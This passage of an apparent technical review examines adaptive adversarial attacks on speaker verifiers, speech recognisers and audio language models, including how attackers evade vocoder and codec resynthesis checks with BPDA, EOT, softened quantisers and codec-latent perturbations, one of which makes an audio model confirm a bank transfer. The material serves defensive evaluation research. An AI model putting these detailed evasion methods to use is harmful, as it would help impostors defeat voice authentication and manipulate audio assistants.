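Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the vocoder check and their own learned mask against an attacker with access to the detector. The attacker followed the gradient of the copy's score, $f(R(x+\delta))$, instead of the original's. The verifier was ECAPA-TDNN, and the mask was the nearly binary version. The table compares the results with those for the unaware attack at the same strength, which was 50 steps for the two iterative attacks and a margin of 0.3 for Carlini and Wagner's. The last two columns show how often the aware attack made the verifier decide wrongly.

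| Detector and attack | Detector's EER, unaware attack | Detector's EER, aware attack | Verifier fooled by original | Verifier fooled by copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocoder, basic iterative method | 1.30% | 12.50% | 69.20% | 83.70% |
| Vocoder, projected gradient descent | 1.10% | 12.10% | 64.70% | 80.80% |
| Vocoder, Carlini and Wagner | 1.80% | 9.80% | 41.60% | 84.80% |
| Mask, basic iterative method | 0.80% | 1.70% | 3.50% | 82.80% |
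| Mask, projected gradient descent | 1.10% | 2.10% | 2.80% | 73.90% |
| Mask, Carlini and Wagner | 1.50% | 5.60% | 1.70% | 42.30% |

The vocoder check's equal error rate (EER) rose roughly tenfold under the two iterative attacks and fivefold under Carlini and Wagner's attack. The mask's EER about doubled under the iterative attacks and nearly quadrupled under Carlini and Wagner's, but it stayed below the vocoder check's under all three.

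Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that attackers can fool the verifier with either the original audio or the masked copy, but "cannot breach both systems simultaneously". In their experiment, samples built for the masked copy rarely worked on the original, and samples built for the original were easy to detect. This doesn't show that no sample works on both, because the attack wasn't designed to find one. Its objective didn't reward a wrong decision on the original or a small gap between the two scores.

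*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a common fault in evaluations. It calls an attacker's objective consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent objective, even a perfect optimiser can fail. The copy's score is inconsistent because it can reach its maximum while the verifier still rejects the original.

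The mask's low EER of 1.70% is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If the verifier bases its decision on the original's score, 96.5% of the aware samples from the basic iterative method would have failed even without a detector, so the EER mostly measures how well the mask detects attacks that pose no threat.

For the vocoder, the results show that a sample can beat both scores. With the basic iterative method, 69.20% of samples fooled the verifier as submitted and 83.70% did so after resynthesis. These shares add up to 152.9%, so at least 52.9% of the samples must have done both. The same calculation gives at least 45.5% for projected gradient descent and 26.4% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. None of these attacks was designed to fool the verifier after resynthesis.

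The two detectors probably differ because the vocoder can pass on only what is in the mel-spectrogram, which resembles the features the verifier uses. A perturbation strong enough to fool the verifier through the vocoder will often fool it directly. By contrast, a network computes the mask from the input, so the attacker may be able to change the copy's score without affecting the original's score by changing which parts the mask deletes.

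The attack aimed at the copy succeeded on 69.20% of trials, compared with 95.80% for the ordinary 50-step attack on the same verifier. These figures probably pool impersonation and evasion, so they don't show whether impersonation was harder.

### How many attacks got past both tests

An attack defeats the whole system only if the sample fools the verifier and its score gap is below the detection threshold. Chen, Wang and colleagues report how often samples fooled the verifier and how well the gaps separated adversarial from genuine samples, but not how often a single sample passed both tests. The EER of 12.50% is therefore not the share of attacks that defeat the whole system.

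The reported figures imply that between 0% and 12.5% of the adversarial samples both fooled the verifier and passed the detector. At the threshold where the detector's EER is 12.50%, 12.5% of the adversarial samples had score gaps small enough to pass. Any number of these could have been successful attacks, including none, because 30.8% of all the adversarial samples did not fool the verifier as submitted.

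But the same threshold flags 12.5% of genuine recordings. A more realistic false positive rate of 1% would require a higher threshold, which would let more attacks pass. The only firm upper limit on the share that pass would be 69.20%, the share that fooled the verifier.

This attacker could probably have evaded detection much more often. At least 52.9% of the samples fooled the verifier both before and after resynthesis, but at most 12.5% had score gaps small enough to avoid being flagged at the EER threshold. So at least 40.4% fooled the verifier both times and were still flagged. The attack probably pushed the resynthesized copy's score as far as it could without moving the original's score as far. Keeping the two scores close together should help an attacker, but these results can't show by how much.

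Wu, Kuo and colleagues reported that, at a false positive rate of 1%, 0.89% of impersonation attempts by unaware attackers got past both the vocoder check and the verifier. An operator would want the same figure for aware attackers.

### A joint attack in speech recognition

In speech recognition, researchers have attacked the outputs for the original and the transformed audio at the same time. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara et al., 2021) transcribes a recording, transforms the audio, transcribes it again and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. It measures the difference as the character error rate, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

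One of their five transformations reduces the audio to an 80-band mel-spectrogram, then rebuilds it using traditional phase estimation instead of a neural vocoder, so it is close to the Griffin-Lim baseline that Wu and colleagues tested. Another, linear predictive coding, models the vocal tract as a filter for each short stretch of speech, then passes random noise through the filter to make new audio. The other three are lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding the amplitude values, and turning down the highest and lowest frequencies.

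Nearly every detection method worked when attackers did not know about the detector and wanted the recogniser to output a chosen phrase. Mel-spectrogram inversion had an area under the ROC curve of 1.00 for all three such attacks, and 0.97 for a single perturbation meant to spoil the transcript of any recording.

The aware attacker wants both transcripts to match a target phrase $t$. Hussain and colleagues wrote the objective as

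$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c_1\,\ell(x+\delta,\, t) + c_2\,\ell(R(x+\delta),\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty < \epsilon$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the recogniser is from producing $t$, and $c$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights. They gave the two transcripts equal weight. Unlike the attack in the mask paper, this one rewards success on the original and on the copy.

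They ran the attack on 100 recordings against the DeepSpeech recogniser. Whenever it succeeded on both versions of a recording, it continued under a tighter limit on the perturbation, so the average final perturbation could be much smaller than the starting limit. The table lists the starting limit and the average final perturbation on the 16-bit integer scale, along with the share of recordings transcribed exactly as the target phrase.

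| Transformation | Starting limit | Final perturbation | Exact target, original | Exact target, copy | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | 100% | n/a | n/a |
| Frequency filtering | 500 | 92 | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounding amplitudes | 500 | 215 | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | 342 | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel-spectrogram inversion | 500 | 500 | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
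| Linear predictive coding | 500 | 500 | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel-spectrogram inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Linear predictive coding | 1,000 | 1,000 | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel-spectrogram inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| Linear predictive coding | 4,000 | 2,167 | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

The three simpler transformations failed at the lowest limit. An area under the ROC curve below 0.5 means that the adversarial samples' transcripts tended to agree better than those of genuine speech. Mel-spectrogram inversion still classified 95.5% of recordings correctly at a limit of 500. It failed only at an average perturbation of about 2,461 (the paper's text gives 2,479), about 30 times what the attack needed with no defence.

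The attacker didn't need two perfect transcripts to evade the detector. At the highest limit, only 31% of the rebuilt copies gave the exact target phrase, but on average their transcripts were within 8% of it, and the detector tolerated differences of up to 33%. An attacker targeting a verification system doesn't need an exact match either, since the two scores need only be within $\tau$ of each other.

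A perturbation of 2,461 is plainly audible. By Hussain and colleagues' measure, which compares peak levels, it was 15 decibels quieter than the speech, whereas the background noise of a quiet room is about 31 decibels quieter than someone talking. This would matter if a person were listening, but there may be no one listening on an automated phone line.

### Does WaveGuard's robustness carry over to verification?

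Hussain and colleagues explain that their defence held up better than similar ones for images because an attacker on a speech recogniser has to produce the intended sequence of characters both before and after the transformation. An attacker on an image classifier has to produce only one intended label both times. By this reasoning, speaker verification should be closer to image classification, and so easier to attack, because the verifier reduces a whole recording to one number.

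The mask paper's results support this. A perturbation budget of 50 raised the vocoder check's EER to 12.50%, even though the attacker ignored one of the two scores. WaveGuard's mel-spectrogram check still had an area of 0.97 at ten times that budget, against an attacker who targeted both transcripts. The comparison is rough because the tasks, models and measures differ, but it gives no reason to expect a verifier's score gap to remain effective until the perturbation is loud.

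WaveGuard also shows how easily a weak attack can make a defence look strong. When the team attacked linear predictive coding with a crude substitute for its gradients, which treated the transformation as if it left the audio unchanged, detection stayed at 100% up to a limit of 16,000, about half of full scale. With a more accurate gradient, the same defence failed at an average perturbation of 2,167. (Using a stand-in for the gradients while running the real defence forward is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.)

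Making the perturbations louder did not help an attacker who was unaware of the defence. Hussain and colleagues took perturbations computed on the unprotected recogniser and scaled them up to between 1,000 and 8,000. The area under the curve stayed at 0.99 for both mel-spectrogram inversion and linear predictive coding.

### How similar checks for images failed

Feature squeezing checks for adversarial images by comparing a classifier's output before and after the image is simplified. Within months, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) described an attack designed to evade it. The attack targeted the version of the detector that compares the outputs for the original image, a copy with its pixel values rounded, and a smoothed copy. He and colleagues tested it on up to 100 images each from a set of handwritten digits and a set of small colour photographs. The attack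 used gradients from the original and smoothed images equally. It left out the rounded copy, which gives no useful gradient, but kept only results for which all three outputs were close enough to pass the detector.

The attack succeeded on every image. The attacked photographs scored as more genuine than the untouched originals, with an average detection score of 0.168 compared with 0.225 (lower means more genuine).

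Evading the defence required larger perturbations in both sets, but they remained much smaller for photographs than for digits. He et al. measured each perturbation's Euclidean length, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The average for photographs rose from 0.214 without the defence to 0.601 with it, and the larger figure corresponds to a typical change of about 1% of the brightness range per colour value. For digits, the average rose from 1.38 to 4.76, and the larger figure corresponds to about 17% per pixel.

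He and colleagues call the perturbations on digits very small, which is debatable. Xu and colleagues, who proposed feature squeezing, had tried an attack on digits that took the defence into account, against a version of the defence with a random rounding threshold. The attack succeeded 46.5% of the time when any wrong answer would do, with an average perturbation length of 3.63, and they describe many of the attacked images as unrecognisable. So the defence did make attacks on digits more visible, but it offered very little protection on the photographs.

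The detector that Roth and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *The Odds are Odd* is a closer parallel to the score gap. It compares a classifier's class scores for an image with its scores for the same image plus random noise, and flags large changes. As with the vocoder check, the operator sets the thresholds for a fixed false positive rate. Roth and colleagues tested an attack that averaged over the random noise, but the attack did not do well. They claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at the perturbation limit that Tramèr and colleagues later used.

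Tramèr and colleagues found that the attack still pushed the classifier's confidence as high as possible, even though abnormally high confidence was one of the signs the detector used. They instead made the adversarial image reproduce the class scores of an ordinary image from another class. These adversarial images fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of them. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attack also had to match those scores under noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false positive rate.

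The same reasoning applies to a verifier. An impostor who knows about the test could aim for the score that the real user would normally get, instead of overshooting. Random noise in the vocoder would probably not hinder this much, since the attack on Roth and colleagues' detector dealt with randomness by averaging over it.

These results are also discouraging for ensembles, such as the six-way combination of vocoders, a codec and added noise that did well against unaware attackers. He and colleagues combined three image detectors that had not been designed to work together. Fooling all three raised the average perturbation only from 0.11 to 0.18. Samples built to fool one detector also fooled another in 92% of cases for one pair and 18% for the least similar pair.

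### What a convincing test would need

Surviving one adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, nearly all of which had been tested against adaptive attacks by their designers. They bypassed all thirteen with known techniques, mainly by choosing better objectives for their attacks. They warn that no single attack works against all defences and that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated.

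A proper test of the vocoder check would optimise the original's score and the gap together, with usable gradients through the vocoder and at several perturbation budgets. It would report the share of impersonation attempts that pass both speaker verification and the vocoder check at a fixed, low false positive rate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds, instead of reporting the average for the best single attack.

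Neither Wu et al. nor Chen, Wang et al. ran such a test. We did not search the 2025 and 2026 literature for an attack that optimises both scores against a vocoder or codec check, so one may already exist.

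## Attacks on vocoders and codecs used as input filters

Several teams have attacked a simpler system than the score-gap check. In this system, a vocoder or codec filters the incoming audio, and the speaker or speech recogniser receives only the copy. The attacker can ignore how the original would score, but to evade the score-gap check they must raise the scores of both the original and the copy and keep them close. A successful attack on a filter shows that the copy's score can be controlled, but the same sample might still leave a large gap between the two scores.

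The check works best if attackers cannot make perturbations survive resynthesis. If they can, it depends on how hard it is to make one perturbation shift the scores of the original and resynthesized audio together.

### Following gradients through resynthesis

To raise the copy's score, an attacker needs to know how each amplitude value in the submitted recording affects it. The chain rule splits this effect into two factors:

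$$\nabla_x f(R(x)) = J_R(x)^{\top}\, g_R, \qquad g_R = \nabla f \text{ evaluated at } R(x)$$

The vector $g_R$ is the verifier's gradient at the copy. The Jacobian matrix $J_R(x)$ contains the effect of every input value on every output value of the resynthesis. For five seconds of speech it would have 6.4 billion entries, but the attacker only needs its product with $g_R$, not the full matrix. Standard machine-learning software computes this product exactly by working backwards from the output one step at a time, as it does in training, provided every step is differentiable.

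An attacker who has the weights of a mel-spectrogram vocoder can treat the vocoder and the verifier as one network, because the Fourier transform, the pooling into bands, the logarithm and the vocoder's layers all have gradients. The main constraint is memory. Joshi and colleagues had to cut their test recordings to five seconds to fit both models on a graphics card.

BPDA is for attackers who lack the weights, or for filters with a step that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real filter forward, which gives the correct copy and the correct $g_R$, and then replaces the Jacobian with that of a differentiable stand-in $q$:

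$$\nabla_x f(R(x)) \approx J_q(x)^{\top}\, g_R$$

The simplest stand-in is the identity, $q(x) = x$. The attacker computes how each value in the copy should change and makes the same change at that position in the original. This is reasonable if the copy follows the original value by value, but a vocoder's copy may not, because the mel-spectrogram discards the phase. Where the copy is half a cycle out of step with the original, raising a value in the copy requires lowering the one in the original, so the identity gradient has the wrong sign.

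Random filters need a further technique. If the filter adds noise, or starts from noise as Parallel WaveGAN does, a perturbation computed for one random draw $r$ may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) maximises the average score instead:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[f(R_r(x+\delta))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

With expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker averages the gradient over a few random draws at every step, or takes one new draw per step and lets the randomness average out across steps. An attacker who doesn't know which bitrate a codec will use can also average over several bitrates. The attacker can combine EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which supplies the gradient for each draw.

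### Parallel WaveGAN in front of a speaker recogniser

Joshi and colleagues placed Parallel WaveGAN in front of an x-vector recogniser and attacked the combination once with BPDA and once with exact gradients. They don't say which function BPDA used in place of the vocoder, but for another defence in the same study they used the identity function.

The main task was speaker identification with 40 speakers and 1,283 test recordings from audiobooks. An attack succeeded if the system named any wrong speaker, which is easier than impersonating a chosen one. Another version of the defence added Gaussian noise before the vocoder, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the −1 to 1 scale. Because this noise is loud, the recogniser was fine-tuned on noisy speech to handle it.

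The table shows the share of recordings the system identified correctly. The middle columns give results for the basic iterative method, with budgets on the −1 to 1 scale.

| Defence and attacker's gradient | No attack | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0% | 83.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Vocoder, BPDA | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
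| Vocoder, exact | 97.0% | 94.7% | 36.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 37.5% |
| Noise and vocoder, BPDA | 95.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| Noise and vocoder, exact | 95.8% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 14.4% | 92.8% |
| Noise alone | 97.0% | 97.7% | 97.2% | 95.8% | 7.5% | 95.3% |

The vocoder appears to be an almost perfect defence against BPDA. With exact gradients and a budget of 0.01, the attack defeated it on almost every recording. Both attacks faced the same vocoder and recogniser, so the difference in results reflects only how poor the BPDA gradient was.

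Running BPDA for longer did not defeat the vocoder. Joshi and colleagues tried attacks of 50 and 100 steps at budgets of 0.001 and 0.01, some with ten random starting points, and accuracy with the vocoder still averaged more than 97 percentage points above that of the undefended system. The exact-gradient attack in the table apparently took seven steps. Even thorough testing with BPDA alone would therefore have made the vocoder look safe.

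The abstract reports an average accuracy of 93% for noise followed by the vocoder. That average comes from attacks using BPDA. With exact gradients, the average over the same 12 attack settings falls to about 76%. More than four fifths of the drop comes from the two loudest settings of the basic iterative method, 0.1 and 0.2, where listeners would notice the attack. At budgets up to 0.01, the combination remained reasonably accurate.

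But most of that came from the noise. Noise alone averages about 73% accuracy on what seems to be the same recogniser, and about 76% on one that the team had retrained more thoroughly with noise. At a budget of 0.01, adding the vocoder lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 86.7%. Under exact gradients, the vocoder without noise averages about 59%, compared with 54% for no defence. Even that overstates the protection, because half of the settings are one-step or transferred attacks that left the undefended recogniser at 90% or more.

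The results for noise may also be too favourable. Joshi and colleagues do not describe averaging the attack over several noise draws at each step, as EOT does. With only a few steps, the attacker had little chance of finding a perturbation that worked for most draws.

### The same filter before a verifier

For speaker verification, Joshi and colleagues used only exact gradients. They ran the attacks on about 37,000 VoxCeleb1 trials and scored only the copy. The table gives the verifier's equal error rate (EER), which they seem to have capped at 50%, whereas Wu and colleagues reported EERs up to 95%.

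| Defence | No attack | Basic iterative method, 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.20% | 48.89% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Vocoder | 3.08% | 23.98% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 41.97% |
| Noise (0.1) and vocoder | 21.29% | 22.28% | 27.89% | 49.48% | 21.23% |

On the 16-bit integer scale, the three budgets are about 3, 33 and 328. The vocoder halved the EER at a budget of 3 and made no difference at 33. The detection experiments described earlier mostly used budgets between these two, from 5 to 20, so an attacker with exact gradients could plausibly control the copy's score with a perturbation as loud as those researchers usually test, or slightly louder.

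Adding noise kept the EER below 30% at a budget of 0.001, but the verifier then had a 21.29% error rate on genuine speech, which is too high for uses such as banking. Even louder noise had reduced identification accuracy only slightly, probably because choosing among 40 known speakers is easier than verifying unfamiliar ones.

These EERs are for the vocoder's copies, and Joshi and colleagues do not report how the same samples scored without the vocoder. The best evidence on that comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose attack on the vocoder's copy at a budget of 50 also fooled the verifier without the vocoder in most trials. Together, the two experiments suggest that an attacker with the weights can get a perturbation through Parallel WaveGAN without serious difficulty, but that it is harder to keep a sample's scores with and without the vocoder close together.

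The difference between BPDA and exact gradients suggests that withholding the weights might help. But instead of using the identity as a stand-in, an attacker could train a similar vocoder with the public Parallel WaveGAN code and use its Jacobian, which should be much closer to the real one. Joshi and colleagues did not try this, and until someone does, the BPDA rows are weak evidence that a secret vocoder is safe.

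### Speech compressors that BPDA did not break

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* tests a wider range of filters on speaker identification. Its 22 transformations include smoothing, frequency filters, added noise and seven conventional speech or audio compressors. None is a neural vocoder or neural codec, but the compressors are the most similar because they also reduce the audio to a compact code and rebuild it.

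Attackers who knew about the transformations could use BPDA, EOT and gradients estimated from the system's outputs. Most of the transformations became ineffective against them. Differentiable transformations, such as smoothing and filtering, are easier to attack because an attacker can compute exact gradients through them. Some of the compressors, which are not differentiable, withstood BPDA, although BPDA usually works against image defences.

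BPDA's failure does not make those compressors good filters, because even attacks that ignored the filter usually succeeded. With perturbations limited to 0.002 on the −1 to 1 scale and 100 steps of projected gradient descent, the system correctly identified only 23.3% of recordings after Opus, 21.8% after Speex and 15.9% after AMR. BPDA's failure is also weak evidence that other attacks would fail. WaveGuard's linear predictive coding withstood an attack that used a crude stand-in for it at every tested loudness, but failed against one that used a better stand-in.

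MP3 and AAC were harder to bypass with a variable bitrate than with a constant bitrate when attackers could only query the system, but easier when attackers had full access. The ranking of these filters therefore depends on the attacker's access.

The most effective defence in the study combined a filter with adversarial training, which trains the recogniser on adversarial samples. The filter groups similar frames of the acoustic features and replaces each group with its average. When attackers had full access to the system, accuracy was 13.62% higher than with adversarial training alone, and the attack took about 100 times as much effort. Other filters did not necessarily improve on adversarial training. This is evidence for changing the recogniser as well as the input, whereas the vocoder check deliberately leaves the recogniser unchanged.

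### Why an identity gradient misleads at the quantiser

Neural codecs are harder to attack with gradients than vocoders because they contain a quantiser. The quantiser's output is constant between jumps, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attacker no information about how to change the input.

The identity avoids zero gradients but wrongly treats every small change as passing through unaltered. The attacker therefore can't tell from the gradient which vectors lie close to a boundary between two entries, where a small push would alter the copy. In the version that Prescott and colleagues tested, the identity replaces the entire codec, so the gradient also leaves out the encoder and decoder.

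Their alternative, SoftVQ-PGD, replaces the hard choice with a weighted average while the attacker is computing the gradient. Let $v$ be the vector that a codebook has to represent and $e_1, \dots, e_M$ its entries. The weights and the softened output are

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert v - e_j \rVert_2^2 / T\right)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{M} \exp\left(-\lVert v - e_\ell \rVert_2^2 / T\right)}, \qquad \tilde{Q}(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\, e_j$$

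Nearby entries get larger weights than distant ones, and the temperature $T$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. As $T$ approaches zero, the nearest entry's weight approaches one and the formula approaches the real quantiser. Each codebook passes the residual, $v - \tilde{Q}(v)$, to the next, as in the ordinary codec.

An invented codebook with two entries, 0 and 1, illustrates what the attacker gains. The real quantiser outputs 0 for any input below 0.5. Each slope in the table is one method's estimate of how much the output changes when the input increases slightly.

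| Input | Real output | True slope | Identity slope | Soft slope, $T = 1$ | Soft slope, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.10 |

At the lower temperature, the slope at 0.4 is about 300 times the slope at 0.1, so the attack concentrates on the choice it can realistically flip. At the higher temperature, the slopes are similar and the attack can still make progress on inputs far from a boundary. Prescott and colleagues lowered the temperature from about 1 to 0.1 over 100 steps. They then measured success against the real codec, so the softened version did not inflate the results.

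### The best codec depth disappears

Prescott and colleagues tested EnCodec, the Descript codec and Mimi as input filters for two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, and varied the number of codebooks from 2 to 32. The attacker aimed to cause any transcription errors, not to produce a chosen phrase. The identity attack averaged over eight slightly noisy versions of the recording at each step.

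The identity attack did less damage than the attack that ignored the codec, despite having five times the budget. With a budget of 0.005 on the −1 to 1 scale, Whisper's word error rate was 7.10% behind EnCodec with six codebooks, not far above the 5.25% for clean speech without a codec. The attack that ignored the codec reached 10.53% with a budget of 0.001, although the codec-aware attacks ran on half as many recordings. Knowing about a defence shouldn't make an attacker worse, so the 7.10% reflects a failure of the attack more than the strength of the codec.

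The identity attack also increased its objective only modestly, even with larger budgets, while SoftVQ-PGD increased it far more. In small trials, changing the number of noisy versions, the noise level or the number of steps did not alter this pattern. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that extra steps achieved little in long BPDA attacks on the vocoder.

At the same budget of 0.005, BPDA with the identity approximation worked better against MP3, raising Whisper's word error rate to 59.15%, compared with 21.87% for Opus. MP3 encodes the waveform's own frequency content, so its output may stay close enough to the original for the identity to approximate it well. BPDA's success therefore depends on the filter, and its failure against one filter is weak evidence that it will fail against another.

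Against attacks that did not account for the codec, an intermediate number of codebooks gave the fewest errors. SoftVQ-PGD caused many more errors at low and intermediate numbers of codebooks, which had seemed safest. Under this attack, the error rate stayed level or fell as the number of codebooks grew in most combinations of codec and recogniser, but the Descript codec in front of Whisper was an exception.

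Coarse quantisation may have given little protection once the attacker could compute its effect, while still damaging the speech. Prescott and colleagues don't claim to have found the strongest attack. They used one temperature schedule for every codec and no random restarts, so a better-tuned attack could do more harm at any depth.

Applying this to speaker verification is an inference. The attacks only had to cause errors, whereas an impostor has to move the score towards one particular speaker, and Prescott and colleagues did not compare outputs before and after the codec. But the quantiser and the method of getting a gradient through it are the same whatever model comes next. The high detection rates for the Descript codec were all measured against attackers who ignored the codec. An operator who used those rates to choose a codec or bitrate could end up with the setting that best disrupts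 attacks designed without regard to the codec, with no assurance about attacks that account for it.

### Perturbing the codec's own representation

An attacker can also perturb a recording in a codec's latent space, the space of vectors that its encoder produces, rather than perturbing the waveform directly. The attacker encodes the recording, adds a perturbation to the vectors, skips the quantiser, and decodes the result into an ordinary audio file. Every step is differentiable. The decoder can only produce the kinds of sound it learned to reconstruct, and another codec is likely to preserve those too.

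*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach against audio language models, which take a recording as input and output text. Its attack, CodecAttack, searches EnCodec's latent space for a perturbation that makes the model produce a chosen phrase, such as a confirmation of a bank transfer. To make the perturbation survive compression, the search runs the audio through Opus at a randomly chosen bitrate and uses the identity as Opus's gradient.

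They compared it with a waveform attack that was trained the same way and was about as loud. The table shows how often one model, Qwen2-Audio, included the exact phrase in its answers to 50 spoken banking requests. The search had used Opus but not MP3 or AAC.

| Compression before the model | Latent attack | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kilobits per second | 10% | 2% |
| Opus, 32 | 50% | 16% |
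| Opus, 64 | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 128 | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 128 | 88% | 24% |
| AAC, 128 | 2% | 0% |

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference between the latent and waveform attacks to frequency. The latent attack put 88.4% of its energy below 4,000 hertz, where codecs use most of their bits, compared with 70.1% for the waveform attack. However, the waveform attack's success hardly changed between 64 and 192 kilobits per second, even though Opus removes less of the signal as the bitrate rises. The waveform attack may have been weak even without compression, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit of working in the latent space.

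AAC blocked the attack on this model but not on Qwen2.5-Omni, where attacks of the same kind succeeded 66% of the time at 128 kilobits per second. In a test on music recordings, attacks computed by averaging over bitrates succeeded up to 60% of the time through Opus at 32 kilobits per second or less. Attacks computed without averaging never succeeded at those bitrates.

The perturbations are loud. In the comparison above, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 5.8 decibels, so the original speech had only about four times the power of the perturbation. In the earlier example with a budget of 40, it had about 2,000 times the power. The words remained intelligible, scoring about 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure, but a listener would probably notice that something was wrong.

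On 19 music recordings, the perturbation from a version of the attack built on the Descript codec was about 13.7 decibels quieter than the codec's own clean output. Without compression, this version succeeded on 7 of the 19 recordings (36.8%). The EnCodec version succeeded on all 19, but its perturbation was slightly more powerful than the music.

After an initial phase, the search alternated between steps with and without Opus, which matters for the score gap because it rewarded success on both the original and the compressed copy. On the banking requests, the phrase appeared in 88% of Qwen2-Audio's answers both without compression and with Opus at 128 kilobits per second, so at least 76% of the recordings must have succeeded both ways. For those recordings, a check that compared the model's answers before and after Opus would have found little change to detect.

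Extending this to a verifier is again an inference. A verifier returns a score, so the attacker would have to match two scores to within the detection threshold. Opus at 128 kilobits per second also changes the audio less than a vocoder or a low-bitrate neural codec does. Roh and colleagues suggest that detection through a codec with a different design could defend against their attack, citing the codec check by Chen, Du and colleagues, but they leave the test to future work.

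### A latent attack on a speaker verifier

Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, applied the idea to speaker verification. They trained a network that takes a recording's Descript codec vectors and the target speaker's embedding, and outputs a perturbation in a single pass. Training rewarded a cosine similarity to the target speaker that was high and clearly above the similarity to the original speaker.

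In tests against ECAPA-TDNN with audiobook speech from 251 speakers, the attack impersonated a chosen speaker in 99.80% of attempts and disguised the original speaker in all of them. It took about 3.5 milliseconds per recording, fast enough that an attacker could alter speech during a live call. The Carlini and Wagner attack took 66 seconds and impersonated the chosen speaker in 82.64% of attempts.

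Projected gradient descent reached only 12.43%, but it ran for just ten steps, each as large as the whole budget (0.01 on the −1 to 1 scale). With steps that large, the amplitude values can swing between the limits without settling. The comparison with that method is therefore weak evidence of how hard ECAPA-TDNN is to attack through the waveform.

A bigger problem is that Bhattacharya and colleagues do not measure how different the adversarial speech sounds. They let each latent value change by at most 2 in either direction, but that limit does not correspond to a fixed loudness of the perturbation. If the resulting changes are large, the network may in effect be converting one voice into another, and the output would be closer to synthetic speech than to speech with a faint perturbation. Their 99.80% success rate is therefore not comparable with rates reported for attacks with a stated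 limit on changes to the waveform.

They did not resynthesise the adversarial speech either, so the size of its score gap is unknown. The gap may be small if the check uses the Descript codec, because the attacker's audio already comes from that codec's decoder and a second pass may change it little. The quantiser could still disrupt the attack, since the attacker skipped it and the perturbed vectors may not be close to any codebook entries. Using a different codec for the check would remove the attacker's most obvious advantage, but CodecAttack also succeeded through MP3, which its search did not use, so a different codec may not be enough on its own.

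## Evidence from channels, synthetic speech and everyday use

Nearly every detection rate so far comes from audio files passed directly from the attacker's program to the verifier. In practice, a bank's customers call from cars and kitchens, over phone lines and internet apps, and some attackers would have to play their audio into a microphone. None of the score-gap experiments so far used telephone calls, and only Wang and colleagues ran the vocoder check on replayed speech. VoxCeleb1's YouTube recordings have gone through ordinary audio compression, but they all arrived by much the same route.

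### How a new channel can break the threshold

The detection threshold keeps false alarms at the target rate only if new callers have score gaps like those of the genuine recordings the operator used to set it. Suppose the signed gaps of genuine speech follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the target false positive rate is 0.1%. The threshold is then 3.29 standard deviations from zero. If a different channel doubles the spread of the gaps, the same threshold is only 1.645 standard deviations from zero, and the system flags 10% of genuine recordings. If the spread increases by 25%, the system flags about 0.85%. Real gaps won't be exactly normal, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive a strict threshold is to changes in spread.

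A traditional telephone call could plausibly widen the spread. It carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, while the vocoder of Wu and colleagues uses mel-spectrograms that cover 80 to 7,600 hertz. The upper bands would be almost empty, which would have been rare in the training data, and the vocoder might fill them with faint sound that wasn't in the caller's recording. The verifier would then score a narrowband original against a copy with extra high frequencies. Filtering VoxCeleb1 down to telephone bandwidth would be an easy way to test this inference.

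In the closest measured result, from Wang and colleagues, a single threshold flagged genuine VoxCeleb2 recordings more than three times as often as audiobooks. The two collections differ in more than the channel, but an operator would face the same mix of differences.

Mismatch can also cause missed attacks. When Wu and colleagues switched to a vocoder trained on other speech, they set a new threshold to keep the false positive rate on target, and the detection rate fell. An operator who recalibrates for every channel should expect the same drop in detection. For a false positive target of 0.1%, recalibrating also takes thousands of genuine recordings from each kind of phone line or app.

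The tests with added noise described earlier don't settle the matter, because that noise was as faint as an adversarial perturbation.

### Speech played through a loudspeaker

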